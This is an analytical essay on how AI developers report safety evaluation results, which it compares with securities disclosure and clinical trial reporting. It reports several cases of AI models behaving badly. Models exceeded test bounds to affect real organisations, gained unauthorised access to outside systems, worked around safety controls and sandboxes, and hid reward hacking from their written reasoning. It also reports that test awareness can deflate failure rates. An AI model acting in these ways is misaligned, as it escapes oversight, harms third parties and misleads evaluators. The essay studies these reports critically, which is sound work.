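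Bowen and colleagues' survey of company practice is also out of date. They found that Anthropic had published results for versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that seldom refused, but none with safeguards in place, while Google had published results for Gemini 1.5 with safeguards, but none for a version that seldom refused. In its September 2026 card, Anthropic states for each test whether it used Mythos 5.1, to show the model's underlying abilities, or Fable 5.1, to show what the general public gets. It also reports attempts to break Fable's safeguards. This is much closer to what Bowen and colleagues wanted, although Anthropic doesn't run every test both ways. For example, it tested Opus 5.5 as a coding and computer-use agent without the extra safeguards used in production, and found that the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. That result alone doesn't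 show how many of those requests would succeed against the finished product.

A hostile reader can easily quote such a result without its context. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that protect the public version, Fable 5, were off. A headline of "one run in five" would be accurate but would not describe how Fable 5 behaves for customers. With only 43 runs, even the rate under those exact conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. Anthropic gives the count, the total and the settings within a few sentences of one another, which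 makes the result harder to misuse.

A developer with good safeguards gains from publishing its model's compliance rates both with and without them. If the model complies with 50% of dangerous requests without safeguards and 1% with them, the two rates show that the safeguards prevent nearly all of that compliance. They also show how much the model's safety depends on its safeguards, which a company with weak safeguards would rather not reveal.

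### What counts as a failure

Even a test of general knowledge needs a rule for what counts as a good answer. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5, and so gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones. Suppose an old model gets 50 of 100 questions right and ten wrong, and declines the rest, while a new one gets 55 right and 18 wrong. The new model does better on correct answers, worse on errors, and slightly worse (37 to 40) if the team subtracts errors from correct answers. Anthropic reported all three changes in one sentence, but it could have claimed an improvement by reporting only the increase in correct answers.

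Teams also have to choose cut-offs. The 43% figure for test awareness in Anthropic's November card counts only transcripts that a judge rated 6 or more out of 10. As cheema explains, ratings of 2 to 5 cover weak evidence, as well as suspicion with no visible effect. The model could therefore have suspected a test in a much larger share of transcripts.

The scoring rule can do more damage if developers also train against it. In its October report, Google describes a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (taking shortcuts that earn a high score without properly doing the task) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model's use of hacking-related words fell by 61%. But according to the passage that Cheng quotes, signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that it never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A team that tracked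 only hacking-related words would have wrongly reported a large improvement.

Suppose there were 1,000 hacks at the start and 112 went unmentioned. If hacks rose by 26%, as signs of hacking did, there were 1,260 at the end and about 459 went unmentioned. Unmentioned hacks would then have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell only about 10%, from 888 to about 801. The 61% therefore reflects how much the model wrote about hacking rather than how many hacks it disclosed.

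*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the episode to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Google volunteered an example in which an obvious metric would have made it look better than it deserved. However, the run was not part of any production model, so disclosing it was less risky than disclosing the same finding about a product would have been.

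A lenient scoring rule lowers legal exposure only while nobody else can score the transcripts. In a lawsuit, the other side's expert may apply a stricter rule to the same conversations. Developers that use tests to find faults also want strict scoring, even if they would prefer to advertise the result from lenient scoring.

### What the failures are divided by

A test with no failures is stronger evidence of safety when it includes more cases. A model that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of getting through 100 independent cases without a failure. At the usual 95% confidence level, 100 cases without a failure therefore rule out only failure rates above about 3%. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%, a team needs about 3,000 cases without a failure.

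If 0.1% of a product's billion users receive dangerous advice, that is a million people. The rate also depends on whether the developer counts users or messages. If each user sends 50 messages a week and one user in 1,000 gets a single dangerous reply, the developer can report a weekly rate of 0.1% of users or 0.002% of messages. Readers usually want the rate per user, but a low rate per message is also relevant if a few people send most of the messages.

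Anthropic reports that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single model outputs) during internal use, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety controls or started other agents with permission checks disabled. That could mean almost 10,000 cases in 100 million completions. Most completions come from tasks where no control blocks the model, so a rate based only on tasks where one did would be higher and more informative.

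The reported rate of a rare incident can depend heavily on the choice of denominator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The scan missed some transcripts, which turned out to contain a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Three in 141,000 is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The second rate is more than 2,500 times lower, even though it includes one more incident. Anthropic had good reason to search widely for missed cases, and it described both searches. But the wider total would be a poor denominator for estimating the risk in a hacking test with internet access, because many of those transcripts came from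 tests that had nothing to do with hacking.

Tesla's crash statistics are the subject of a longer-running dispute of this kind. In its vehicle safety report for the first quarter of 2021, the company reported one crash for every 4.19 million miles driven with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. It reported one per 2.05 million miles for Teslas without Autopilot engaged but with other active safety features, and one per 484,000 miles for all US vehicles. Critics objected that drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile anyway.

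Suppose Autopilot has no effect on safety, and cars crash once per four million miles on highways and once per million miles elsewhere. If 90% of Autopilot miles but only 40% of other miles are on highways, Autopilot will average one crash per 3.1 million miles and ordinary driving one per 1.4 million. Autopilot will then look about twice as safe even though it prevented no crashes. When Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, adjusted Tesla's figures for road type and drivers' ages, most of Autopilot's apparent advantage over other Tesla driving disappeared.

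The numerators differ too. Tesla counts crashes that set off an airbag or another active restraint, whereas the national figure came from police-reported crashes. The US road safety regulator noted in 2024 that airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes.

Tesla defends its count as conservative. It includes crashes up to five seconds after Autopilot switches off, and Tesla says it captures nearly any crash at about 12 miles per hour or more. In its impact report for 2022, Tesla labelled Autopilot's miles as mostly highway and gave a separate rate of 0.31 crashes per million miles for a newer system used mostly on other roads, compared with 0.68 for Teslas driven without either system. This breakdown partly answers the objection about roads, but it doesn't account for the fact that drivers choose when to switch the system on and may take over when conditions get difficult.

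A developer can report a smaller number by using a broad denominator, but critics can easily reanalyze the figure. A company that believes its product would still look good in a like-for-like comparison has strong reason to publish the breakdown.

### What the result is compared with

In one test, Anthropic put Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment that the model was not supposed to leave. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5. This rate was 92% lower than that of Mythos 5 but almost the same as that of Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released only weeks earlier. Readers who have both comparisons can see that most of the improvement came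 before Mythos 5.2.

One caveat affects all of these numbers. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. To illustrate with invented proportions, suppose the model suspects a test in 80% of scenarios, and breaks out in 1% of those and 11.5% of the rest. Its overall rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 11.5%, or 3.1%. In real use, where it might seldom suspect a test, the rate could be close to 11.5%. The suspicion may have had no effect on the real result, but a model that is better at recognising tests can get a lower score without being any safer, so the drop from 39% is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks.

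Anthropic chose to publish the 3.1% with the caveat, which weakened a good result but also made it harder for anyone to argue later that the result had misled them.

Developers also choose how to express a comparison. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled, and calls this a 10.2% relative increase. It is also a rise of 8.3 percentage points, or a 44% cut in the share of vulnerabilities missed. A marketing department might choose the 44% figure, and so might a safety team worried about attackers. Readers who have the two original scores can calculate all three figures.

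Given the Raine suit, a developer might leave the previous model out of its published results as a precaution. But readers need that model's results unless the new model is clearly better and users of the old one can switch to it.

### Where to draw the line for a pass

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, its threshold for a model that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Part of the evidence came from a 16-hour exercise in which people worked with the model on two scientific problems. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in that time without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

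Mowshowitz agreed that the model fell short of the threshold but complained that Anthropic hadn't made clear what higher number would have reached it. Without that number, readers can follow the trend from one model to the next but can't predict when the company will change its conclusion.

A vague threshold gives a developer room to release the model and a regulator less to enforce. Vagueness can also be honest, since nobody knows which score in such an exercise marks the point of real danger. A precise number can be arbitrary, as Bowen and colleagues say theirs is.

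Even with a precise threshold, a team can make a pass more likely by repeating the test. A model with a 50% chance of passing has an 87.5% chance of passing at least once in three independent tries. A team could also move the threshold or pick a different main result after seeing the data, which medical researchers call outcome switching. A threshold therefore helps readers only if the developer sets it beforehand and reports every attempt. Doing so gives the developer strong evidence that it was careful if the model passes, but it gives a plaintiff equally strong evidence against the developer if the model fails and the developer releases it anyway.

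### Numbers or prose

Finally, the developer decides whether to publish a number at all. For its Llama 3.1 model, Meta wrote only that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities", which Bowen and colleagues criticise as vague. Readers can't tell how large an uplift the test could have detected or what Meta would have considered meaningful. The statement would also be hard for an opponent to prove false.

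*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies should disclose information about the models they use for their own research and engineering, including how long these models work without human direction and what proportion of changes to the training process an expert reviews. The paper acknowledges that a company that admits to little oversight could attract public or regulatory scrutiny. It suggests publishing high-level summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders.

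This would work well for details that could help an attacker or a competitor, but less well for a figure that is sensitive mainly because it looks bad. "Experts review most changes" would be accurate whether they reviewed 51% or 99%, and the public couldn't tell which. Charnock and colleagues concede that summaries can't remove the risk that regulators will object to what they learn, but argue that developers still benefit because they can deal with a problem before it becomes an incident or an enforcement action.

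A written explanation helps readers most when it accompanies a number. Anthropic published the score behind its "inconclusive" influence-campaign result, so readers could disagree with the label. For the developer, the explanation makes it less likely that someone will quote the number as if it described everyday use.

### One result written two ways

Suppose a developer tests whether its new chatbot, Model 4, helps people secretly track a partner. It uses 400 single requests and 150 simulated conversations of 20 turns each, which its staff wrote to be difficult. Before testing, the developer decided that at most 10% of the conversations could contain any harmful help.

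| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Model 4, single requests | 2 unsafe replies in 400 (0.5%) |
| Model 4, conversations, safeguards on | 18 of 150 contained harmful help (12%), in 21 of 3,000 replies |
| Model 4, conversations, safeguards off | 33 of 150 (22%) |
| Model 3, conversations, safeguards on | 12 of 150 (8%) |
| Model 2, conversations, safeguards on | 45 of 150 (30%) |

A defensive version might read:

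> We tested Model 4 extensively for misuse in covert tracking. More than 99% of its replies were safe, and it gave harmful help in 60% fewer conversations than Model 2.

Both figures are accurate. Across the single requests and the conversations with safeguards on, 3,377 of 3,400 replies were safe, and 18 is 60% less than 45. But the developer counted replies for one figure and conversations for the other. It also left out the limit and the model its customers were using until now.

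A candid version takes more space:

> We tested whether Model 4 helps someone secretly track a partner. In 150 simulated conversations, which we made harder than ordinary use, it gave harmful help at least once in 18 (12%, with an uncertainty range of roughly 8% to 18%). Model 3 did so in 12 (8%), a difference that could be chance. With safeguards off, Model 4 did so in 33 (22%). Model 4 exceeded the 10% limit we had set. We then added a filter that stops 16 of the 18 failures, and released the model. We have not yet tested the filter on new conversations.

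In the candid version, the company discloses a failure rate and a missed limit, and admits that the repair is barely tested. A person harmed by a stalker could quote this against the company on the day it was published. If the company published the defensive version instead, that person would first have to obtain the table in discovery.

The sentence in the candid version that the company's lawyers would most want to remove is probably the one about the missed limit. Without it, readers would still have the failure rate and both comparisons, but they would not know that the company had released a model that failed its own test. The company could avoid having to write that sentence next time by not setting a limit.

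## What securities disclosure shows about litigation and candour

An AI developer's lawyers may want to cut a sentence about a missed safety limit, but it is hard to find out how often they succeed, because there are few developers and they keep their drafts private. Accounting researchers have studied the same question among listed companies for more than thirty years, usually by counting earnings forecasts. US law requires listed companies to report their earnings every quarter but lets them choose whether to forecast them. Researchers can easily count these forecasts and check them against the reported earnings.

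These studies suggest that the threat of a lawsuit can either increase or reduce what companies disclose. It often prompts them to warn of bad news and discourages them from making optimistic forecasts, and changes in the law have both raised and lowered the total number of forecasts.

### Do early warnings prevent suits or attract them?

In 1994 the accounting researcher Skinner published a study of 93 randomly chosen NASDAQ companies from 1981 to 1990. They volunteered information about earnings only once for every ten quarterly announcements. But according to *Strategic Silence, Insider Selling and Litigation Risk* (Billings and Cedergren, 2015), Skinner found that 25% of companies facing very bad earnings news warned investors in advance, while only 6% of those facing very good news announced it early. Skinner attributed the difference to fear of liability. Investors who buy shares shortly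 before bad news comes out lose money and may sue. An early warning reduces the number of these investors and weakens their grounds for complaint.

The companies also tended to give good news as a figure or a range for annual earnings per share, and bad news as a general statement about the current quarter. With a general statement, a company can warn investors without giving them a number to hold it to.

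Less encouragingly, Jennifer Francis, Donna Philbrick and Katherine Schipper found in the same year that companies that made more voluntary disclosures also faced more shareholder suits, according to *Shareholder litigation and corporate disclosure* (Bourveau, Lou and Wang, 2018). A manager could conclude that issuing warnings makes lawsuits more likely.

Companies with the worst news have the most reason to warn investors and are also the most likely to be sued. Imagine 200 companies, half with mildly bad news and half with terrible news, and assume that a warning halves the chance of a suit in both groups. Of the 100 companies with mildly bad news, 20 warn and 80 stay silent, and investors sue 5% of those that warn and 10% of those that don't. Of the 100 with terrible news, 80 warn and 20 stay silent, and investors sue 30% of those that warn and 60% of those that don't. In total, investors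 sue 25 of the 100 companies that warn and only 20 of the 100 that don't.

In a second study, *Earnings Disclosures and Stockholder Lawsuits* (1997), Skinner found that voluntary disclosures were more common in quarters that led to suits, but he concluded that this was because the news was worse. After accounting for how bad the news was, he found some evidence that earlier disclosure was associated with smaller settlements. In *Does disclosure deter or trigger litigation?* (2005), Field, Lowry and Shu simultaneously estimated the effect of disclosure on suits and of suits on disclosure. They found no evidence that disclosure triggers suits, and some evidence that it may deter certain types.

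OpenAI publishes detailed self-harm scores and also faces dozens of suits over suicides. ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users could account for both, so inferring that one caused the other could repeat that manager's mistake.

Warning investors of bad news seems to lower the risk of a lawsuit, yet most managers don't do it. Billings and Cedergren started from 107,307 quarterly announcements made in the decade after October 2000 and found that 74% of companies with bad news coming gave no warning. Even among companies that had recently issued forecasts, 52% gave none. Managers were less likely to warn when they and other insiders had sold more shares in the two weeks after the previous earnings report. Billings and Cedergren also compared sued companies with similar ones that weren't sued. Silence and insider selling were each associated with a higher risk of a suit, and the risk was higher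 still when both occurred.

Their result is a reason not to blame lawyers whenever managers stay silent. Some of these managers apparently kept quiet because they were selling shares, even though a warning would probably have reduced their company's legal risk.

### What companies say after a lawsuit

Another approach is to follow companies that investors have sued. *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2008) examined 827 class actions over disclosure, in which a few investors sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, filed between 1996 and 2005. After a suit, companies were less likely to hold earnings calls or issue forecasts. The forecasts they did issue were shorter-term and less often numerical, and the numerical ones were more often wide ranges.

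The companies' forecasts were about as accurate as before, so Rogers and Van Buskirk concluded that litigation encourages companies to cut the kinds of disclosure for which investors might later hold them accountable. For safety reporting, the change from precise numbers to ranges and words may matter more than the fall in volume, because a reader who counts pages or topics would miss that change.

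Lowry, in *Discussion of ‘shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior’*, accepts that disclosure became scarcer and less precise but questions how much can be learned from this, partly because companies that investors sue have usually just had unexpected bad news and might forecast less for that reason alone.

A fall in the total number of disclosures can hide a rise in some kinds. Between 2001 and 2015, investors brought 654 suits over earnings disclosures for which the sued company can be compared with a similar one that was not sued. After being sued, companies issued fewer forecasts overall, but only forecasts of good or neutral news declined. Warnings of bad news became more frequent and came earlier. Companies that had issued no forecasts before the suit became more likely to start, and executives gave longer prepared remarks on conference calls.

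This is close to what Marinovic and Varas's model predicts. It also makes OpenAI's decision to publish low mental health scores after the Raine suit look less surprising, since a company that has been sued may conclude that concealment is riskier than disclosure.

### How the 1995 safe harbour works

In surveys before 1995, many chief executives said they avoided forecasts for fear of shareholder suits. Skinner, in *Do the SEC's Safe Harbor Provisions Encourage Forward-Looking Disclosures?*, agreed that legal worries often stopped companies from issuing earnings forecasts, and argued that stronger protection would lead to more forecasts. This fits his earlier finding about warnings, because a company can face complaints for saying too much, when a hopeful forecast turns out wrong, or too little, when it fails to warn investors.

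In the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, Congress created a safe harbour for listed companies' forward-looking statements. *Adding Meaning to “Meaningful Cautionary Statements”* (2012) sets out three ways a company can use it to defeat a private suit. The company wins if the statement was immaterial, if it came with meaningful cautionary statements, or if the investors can't prove that the speaker actually knew it was false. Investors can't meet that last requirement by proving recklessness, although recklessness is enough for most fraud claims.

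Under the Act, a meaningful caution identifies important factors that could make the outcome different from the forecast. Suppose a listed developer writes, "We expect our next model to give dangerous medical advice in fewer than 1% of long conversations." Adding that "AI involves risks" would do little to protect the developer, because it identifies no such factor. Adding "Our filter misses questions written in slang, and we have not yet found a fix" would do much more. A company that wants the protection therefore has to tell investors something specific.

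The three routes are alternatives, and several federal appeals courts have concluded that adequate warnings protect a forecast even if the speaker knew it was false. *Adding Meaning to “Meaningful Cautionary Statements”* argues against this generous treatment and for a narrow reading that protects investors.

The safe harbour has three limits that matter for AI developers. First, it covers only predictions, so it would not protect a statement about past results, such as "our current model gave dangerous advice in 7% of long conversations". Most of a system card consists of such statements. Second, it does not apply to suits by injured users or to enforcement by the SEC. Third, Congress excluded initial public offerings, when investors have the least experience of a company's forecasts. Anthropic could not rely on the Act for predictions in the registration statement for its own offering,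 although an older doctrine developed by judges gives some protection to predictions that come with specific warnings.

### Did the safe harbour bring more forecasts?

*The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward‐Looking Information* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) studied 523 computer hardware, software and drug companies. After the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, more of them issued earnings and sales forecasts, and the average number of forecasts rose. The increase was larger at companies that had been at greater risk of being sued, as one would expect if the Act was the cause. Forecast errors did not grow, and the forecasts did not become more optimistic.

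An earlier version of the study, described in a press release (Stanford Business School, 1998), covered 1,178 forecasts that 547 companies issued in 1994 and 1996. Most of the increase in forecasts came from good news about the more distant future and bad news about the near future. Some companies, especially in computing, also gave narrower ranges. Rogers and Van Buskirk found that ranges widened after lawsuits, so in both studies forecasts were less precise when the legal danger was greater.

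The study can't fully separate the safe harbour's effect from the effects of other changes. The Act applied nationwide at once, so no similar companies remained under the old rules for comparison. It also made class actions harder to bring in other ways, and the economy and the technology industry were changing too. The Stanford release acknowledges that the SEC had found little effect on corporate disclosure.

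Some of the legal risk also moved to state courts. After the Act's first year, the SEC noted that state suits had reportedly increased and that many ran alongside a federal case, apparently to get around the Act's procedures. Rosen, a lawyer who defended companies in such cases, argued that the Act could not achieve what Congress wanted without further legislation, and in 1998 Congress passed a law moving most of these class actions to federal court. AI developers face the same problem on a larger scale, because protection against one kind of claimant leaves them exposed to the others.

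*The Risks of Disclosure* (2015) takes the opposite view from Johnson and colleagues. It links greater disclosure since the Act to higher litigation costs and suggests that the Act "may have had a chilling effect on corporate public disclosure". This is plausibly because the Act requires investors to identify each statement that misled them, and a company that discloses more gives them more statements to choose from. But this link could again reflect worse underlying news, and the study looked at only one consequence of disclosure.

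### State limits on suits against managers

A law that affects some companies and not others gives researchers a better test. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 US states adopted "universal demand" laws, which made derivative suits harder to bring. In a derivative suit, shareholders sue a company's managers on the company's behalf, for self-dealing, for example. The new laws required shareholders to first ask the board of directors to sue, and boards usually refuse because their members are among the defendants. The number of derivative suits fell by about a third.

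Bourveau and colleagues compared companies incorporated in states with these laws to companies incorporated elsewhere, before and after each law. Their forecast data covered 30,873 company-years (one company observed for one year) from 1998 to 2007. Forecasts became 12.13% more frequent, the management discussion in annual reports grew 6.67% longer, and voluntary filings about company events rose 7.76%.

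The first of these figures depends on the choice of metric. Bourveau and colleagues measured the logarithm of one plus the number of forecasts, to keep companies with no forecasts in the data. Converted back to a count at the sample average, the result is a rise of about 29%, from roughly 0.8 forecasts a year to 1.1. Both figures are correct, but they give different impressions of how much the laws mattered.

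The design rules out several other explanations. Disclosure did not start to rise until the year a law was adopted, and it stayed higher afterwards. The effect appeared among companies at high risk of a derivative suit but not among those at low risk. Forecasts of good and bad news increased by similar amounts and became more precise, so managers were not just using their new freedom to hide bad results. The length of the management discussion is the weakest of the three measures because, as Bourveau and colleagues acknowledge, companies can also use long text to obscure things.

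However, shareholder demand may explain more of the increase than fear of suits does. Shareholders who can no longer sue easily may demand more information so that they can watch managers in other ways. For forecasts, the effect was largest at companies with scattered institutional shareholders, where shareholders depend most on lawsuits. Bourveau and colleagues concluded that both mechanisms were at work, but that shareholder demand seemed more important for forecasts.

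### A ruling that covered only the western states

*Company lawsuit risk may be disagreeable to its execs but benefits investors* (American Accounting Association, 2019) describes a study by Joel Houston, Chen Lin, Sibo Liu and Lai Wei that used a court decision and found the opposite result. In 1999 the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states ruled that investors must plead facts strongly suggesting that a company had been "deliberately reckless", while courts elsewhere accepted ordinary recklessness. The number of class actions then fell 50% more in those nine states than elsewhere.

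The four researchers matched 467 companies in the nine states with 467 similar ones elsewhere and followed them from four years before the ruling to four years after. Before the ruling, both groups issued forecasts about equally often. Three years after it gave companies in the nine states less to fear from investors, those companies averaged 2.5 forecasts a year and the others 3.5. Companies in the nine states were also about 6% less likely than the others to issue any forecast in a given year.

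The western states include Silicon Valley, and technology shares collapsed in 2000, during the study period, so the result depends heavily on how well the researchers matched companies. But they also found in two other cases that companies were less likely to issue forecasts when their legal risk was lower. Western companies became more likely to issue forecasts after the US Supreme Court replaced the western court's stricter rule with a more uniform standard in 2007. Companies in Nevada became less likely to do so after a 2001 state law reduced their legal risk. Other researchers studied a 2010 Supreme Court ruling that stopped people who had bought shares on foreign exchanges from suing in US courts. Companies with more of their trading abroad cut their forecasts by more.

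| Legal change | Suits it made harder | What companies did |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour, 1995 | Mainly class actions over predictions | Issued more forecasts |
| State demand laws, 1989–2005 | Derivative suits against managers | Issued about 29% more forecasts |
| Western appeals court ruling, 1999 | Class actions over both statements and silence | Issued 2.5 forecasts a year, against 3.5 elsewhere |
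| Nevada law, 2001 | Suits against managers | Became less likely to issue forecasts |
| Supreme Court ruling, 2010 | Suits by buyers on foreign exchanges | Cut forecasts more if they had more foreign trading |

### Why the results conflict

Robinson, Skinner and Wang, who study companies' sustainability reports, distinguish two fears of litigation. Managers who fear being sued for withholding bad news will disclose more, while those who fear being sued over a statement that proves inaccurate will disclose less. Which fear is stronger depends on the circumstances.

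This explains the contrast between the safe harbour and the western ruling fairly well. The safe harbour made forecasting legally safer but did not generally excuse misleading silence, so companies issued more forecasts. The western ruling made every fraud claim harder to pursue, including claims that a company had hidden bad news behind reassuring statements. If companies had been issuing forecasts largely to protect themselves from those claims, they had less reason to continue.

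The distinction doesn't explain all the findings. The state demand laws also made a whole category of suit, the derivative suit, harder to bring, yet disclosure went up. Derivative suits concern managers' conduct more broadly than class actions over share prices do, and shareholders' demand for information may have outweighed any loss of pressure on managers. The studies also don't all cover the same companies or years, so some of the conflict between their findings may have nothing to do with law.

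The best-designed studies therefore make it likely that a narrow protection for candid statements has a different effect from a broad barrier against suits. I would put more weight on that difference than on the size of any one estimate. The studies do not support a general rule that less litigation means more candour, or less.

### Massey Energy's injury rate

Earnings have a standard definition, and auditors check them. Companies also publish operating metrics that they choose themselves, and two large shareholder suits concerned such choices.

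Massey Energy, an American coal company, used its rate of "non-fatal days lost" as evidence of its safety, telling investors that the rate was better than the industry average. The rate is the number of injuries that made miners miss work for every 200,000 hours worked, which is about how many hours a hundred people work in a year.

On 5 April 2010 an explosion at Massey's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Those deaths would not have raised the injury rate, which by definition excludes fatalities. A build-up of gas or coal dust doesn't raise it either until somebody gets hurt, so a mine could have an excellent rate the day before a disaster. If an AI developer reports only how often its model fails in everyday use, its figures similarly miss the risk of rare catastrophes.

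Investors sued, alleging that Massey had understated its injuries and used its safety claims to hide a record of serious violations. In March 2012 Judge Irene Berger refused to dismiss the suit. Massey had argued that its statements about safety were puffery, but the company had repeatedly promoted its safety record and backed it with a number. Alpha Natural Resources, which had bought Massey in 2011, later settled for $265 million, so no jury decided whether the rate was false.

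A criminal case over the same mine shows how uncertain such claims can be. In 2015 a jury convicted Massey's former chief executive, Don Blankenship, of conspiring to violate mine safety standards but acquitted him of making false statements to the SEC and of securities fraud.

The injury rate was a standard measure in the mining industry, but the parties still disputed the count and what it implied. A common metric for AI safety would make developers easier to compare, but plaintiffs could still sue them over what they left out of the numerator.

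### Twitter's monthly and daily users

In November 2014, Twitter told analysts that it expected to reach 550 million monthly active users in the "intermediate" term and more than a billion in the longer term. Investors later alleged that Twitter's managers relied internally on daily active users, a better measure of engagement, and knew that engagement was weak while emphasising the monthly figure to the market.

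Monthly and daily user counts can easily move in opposite directions, even when both are accurate. If a service's monthly users rise from 300 million to 310 million while its daily users fall from 150 million to 140 million, its audience has grown by 3% on one measure and shrunk by 7% on the other. The share of monthly users who visit on a given day has dropped from 50% to 45%.

In October 2017 Judge Jon Tigar dismissed some of the claims, partly because the safe harbour protected forward-looking statements, but let others, about user engagement, go ahead. In September 2021, just before trial, Twitter agreed to pay $809.5 million to settle the case. It denied wrongdoing, and as with Massey, no jury reached a verdict.

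A settlement of that size suggests what plaintiffs would look for in an AI company's files, though it doesn't establish that a company must publish every metric it uses internally. If a developer's staff use a model's failure rate in long conversations to decide whether to release it, but the company tells investors only its failure rate on single replies, the difference between the two rates would be an obvious place for plaintiffs to start.

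### The SEC's 2020 guidance on metrics

In January 2020 the SEC issued guidance on the performance metrics that companies discuss in their reports, such as active users, sales per store or staff turnover. The SEC expects a company to define each metric and explain how it is calculated, why it is useful to investors and how managers use it. If a metric depends on estimates or assumptions, the company should consider whether investors need to know about them.

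Under the guidance, a company that changes its method should also consider disclosing what changed, why, and how the change affected the figures. It may need to recalculate earlier figures so that investors can compare them with the new ones. The SEC also reminded companies to have reliable internal procedures for producing the numbers.

For an AI safety test, the most useful of these requests are probably those about how managers use the metric and about changes in method. The first would reveal a gap like the one Twitter's investors alleged. The second would apply whenever a developer replaces an easy test with a harder one, as OpenAI did with its self-harm tests. If the developer ran both tests on the same model, readers could distinguish a change in the model from a change in the test.

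The guidance interprets existing rules and leaves companies free to choose their metrics. It applies to what companies report to investors, so it would not ordinarily cover a system card.

### From earnings forecasts to safety results

The finding that applies most readily to AI developers is that legal risk affects how companies disclose information as well as how much they disclose. Companies under legal pressure have given fewer numbers, wider ranges and more cautious wording. An AI developer could make the same changes to a safety report and still cover the same subjects. The distinction between fear of being sued for a statement and fear of being sued for an omission should also apply, since developers face suits over both.

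AI developers probably have less incentive to warn early than companies expecting a bad quarter. A company that hides a bad quarter can delay the news by a few weeks at most, because it must publish its earnings on a known date. A developer that hides a bad safety result may never have to reveal it unless somebody sues or a law such as SB 53 requires a summary. Much of the evidence that lawsuits lead companies to disclose bad news comes from cases where the news would soon have come out anyway.

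Investors also differ from chatbot users as claimants. An investor who has received a warning can decide not to buy the shares and so avoid the loss that would have led to a suit. A warning in a system card seldom gives a chatbot's users the chance to avoid harm.

The other large difference is measurement. Accounting rules define earnings, auditors check the annual figures, and anyone can compare a forecast with the result. A developer defines its own failure rate, and no later figure settles whether it was right, so it is harder to prove that a safety claim is false than that an earnings figure is. Massey and Twitter are closer parallels in this respect than any study of forecasts, but they are only two cases, both settled, and can't show how often companies choose metrics for legal reasons.

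These estimates, such as the 29% rise in earnings forecasts, don't show how many more safety results AI developers would publish if the law protected them. A company has to calculate its earnings whether or not it issues a forecast, but a developer that fears a safety result can decide not to run the test. Studies that count forecasts can't detect that kind of decision.

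## What clinical trial reporting shows about selection and reanalysis

Clinical trials resemble AI safety tests more closely than earnings forecasts do. A drug company that runs a trial chooses the patients, the length and the outcomes it will measure, such as deaths or scores on a depression scale. It also has a lot of influence over what doctors read about the results. But before a trial starts, its organisers usually write a protocol, a plan that lists the outcomes and identifies the one or two that matter most (the primary outcomes). Researchers who obtain the protocol can compare it with the published article, whereas outsiders can seldom compare a system card with an earlier plan.

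### Outcomes that changed between the plan and the article

In *Empirical evidence for selective reporting of outcomes in randomized trials* (2004), Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared protocols with published articles for 102 trials that the ethics committees for Copenhagen and Frederiksberg approved in 1994 and 1995. In 51 of the 82 trials with a stated primary outcome (62%), the researchers had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome by publication. None of the articles reported these changes.

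This is outcome switching, and the 62% includes switches made for any reason. Of the 51 trials, 16 had changes that favoured statistically significant primary outcomes (results that chance alone would seldom produce), 14 had changes in the opposite direction, and the rest were mixed or unclear.

The evidence of bias is stronger for how fully the articles reported each outcome. For outcomes measuring a treatment's benefits, the odds of being fully reported were 2.4 times as high when the result was statistically significant as when it was not. Chan and colleagues illustrate this ratio as fully reporting 71% of significant outcomes and 50% of non-significant ones. For harms, the odds were 4.7 times as high, though that estimate comes from only 18 trials.

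If researchers had mainly been hiding evidence of danger, one might expect them to report significant harms less fully, not more. However, a significant result on a harm can also mean that the new treatment was safer than the alternative, and the analysis didn't separate those results from ones showing that it was more harmful.

Chan and colleagues also asked the researchers whether they had left any outcomes unreported. Of the 49 who answered, 42 said no, although their own protocols or articles showed otherwise. An outsider who only asks a company whether it has withheld test results might get a similarly unreliable answer.

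The problem persisted in leading journals. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five of these journals published over six weeks in late 2015. The journals had endorsed a guideline that lets authors change outcomes if they disclose the change, and *COMPare* counted disclosed changes as correct. It still found discrepancies in 58 trials (87%).

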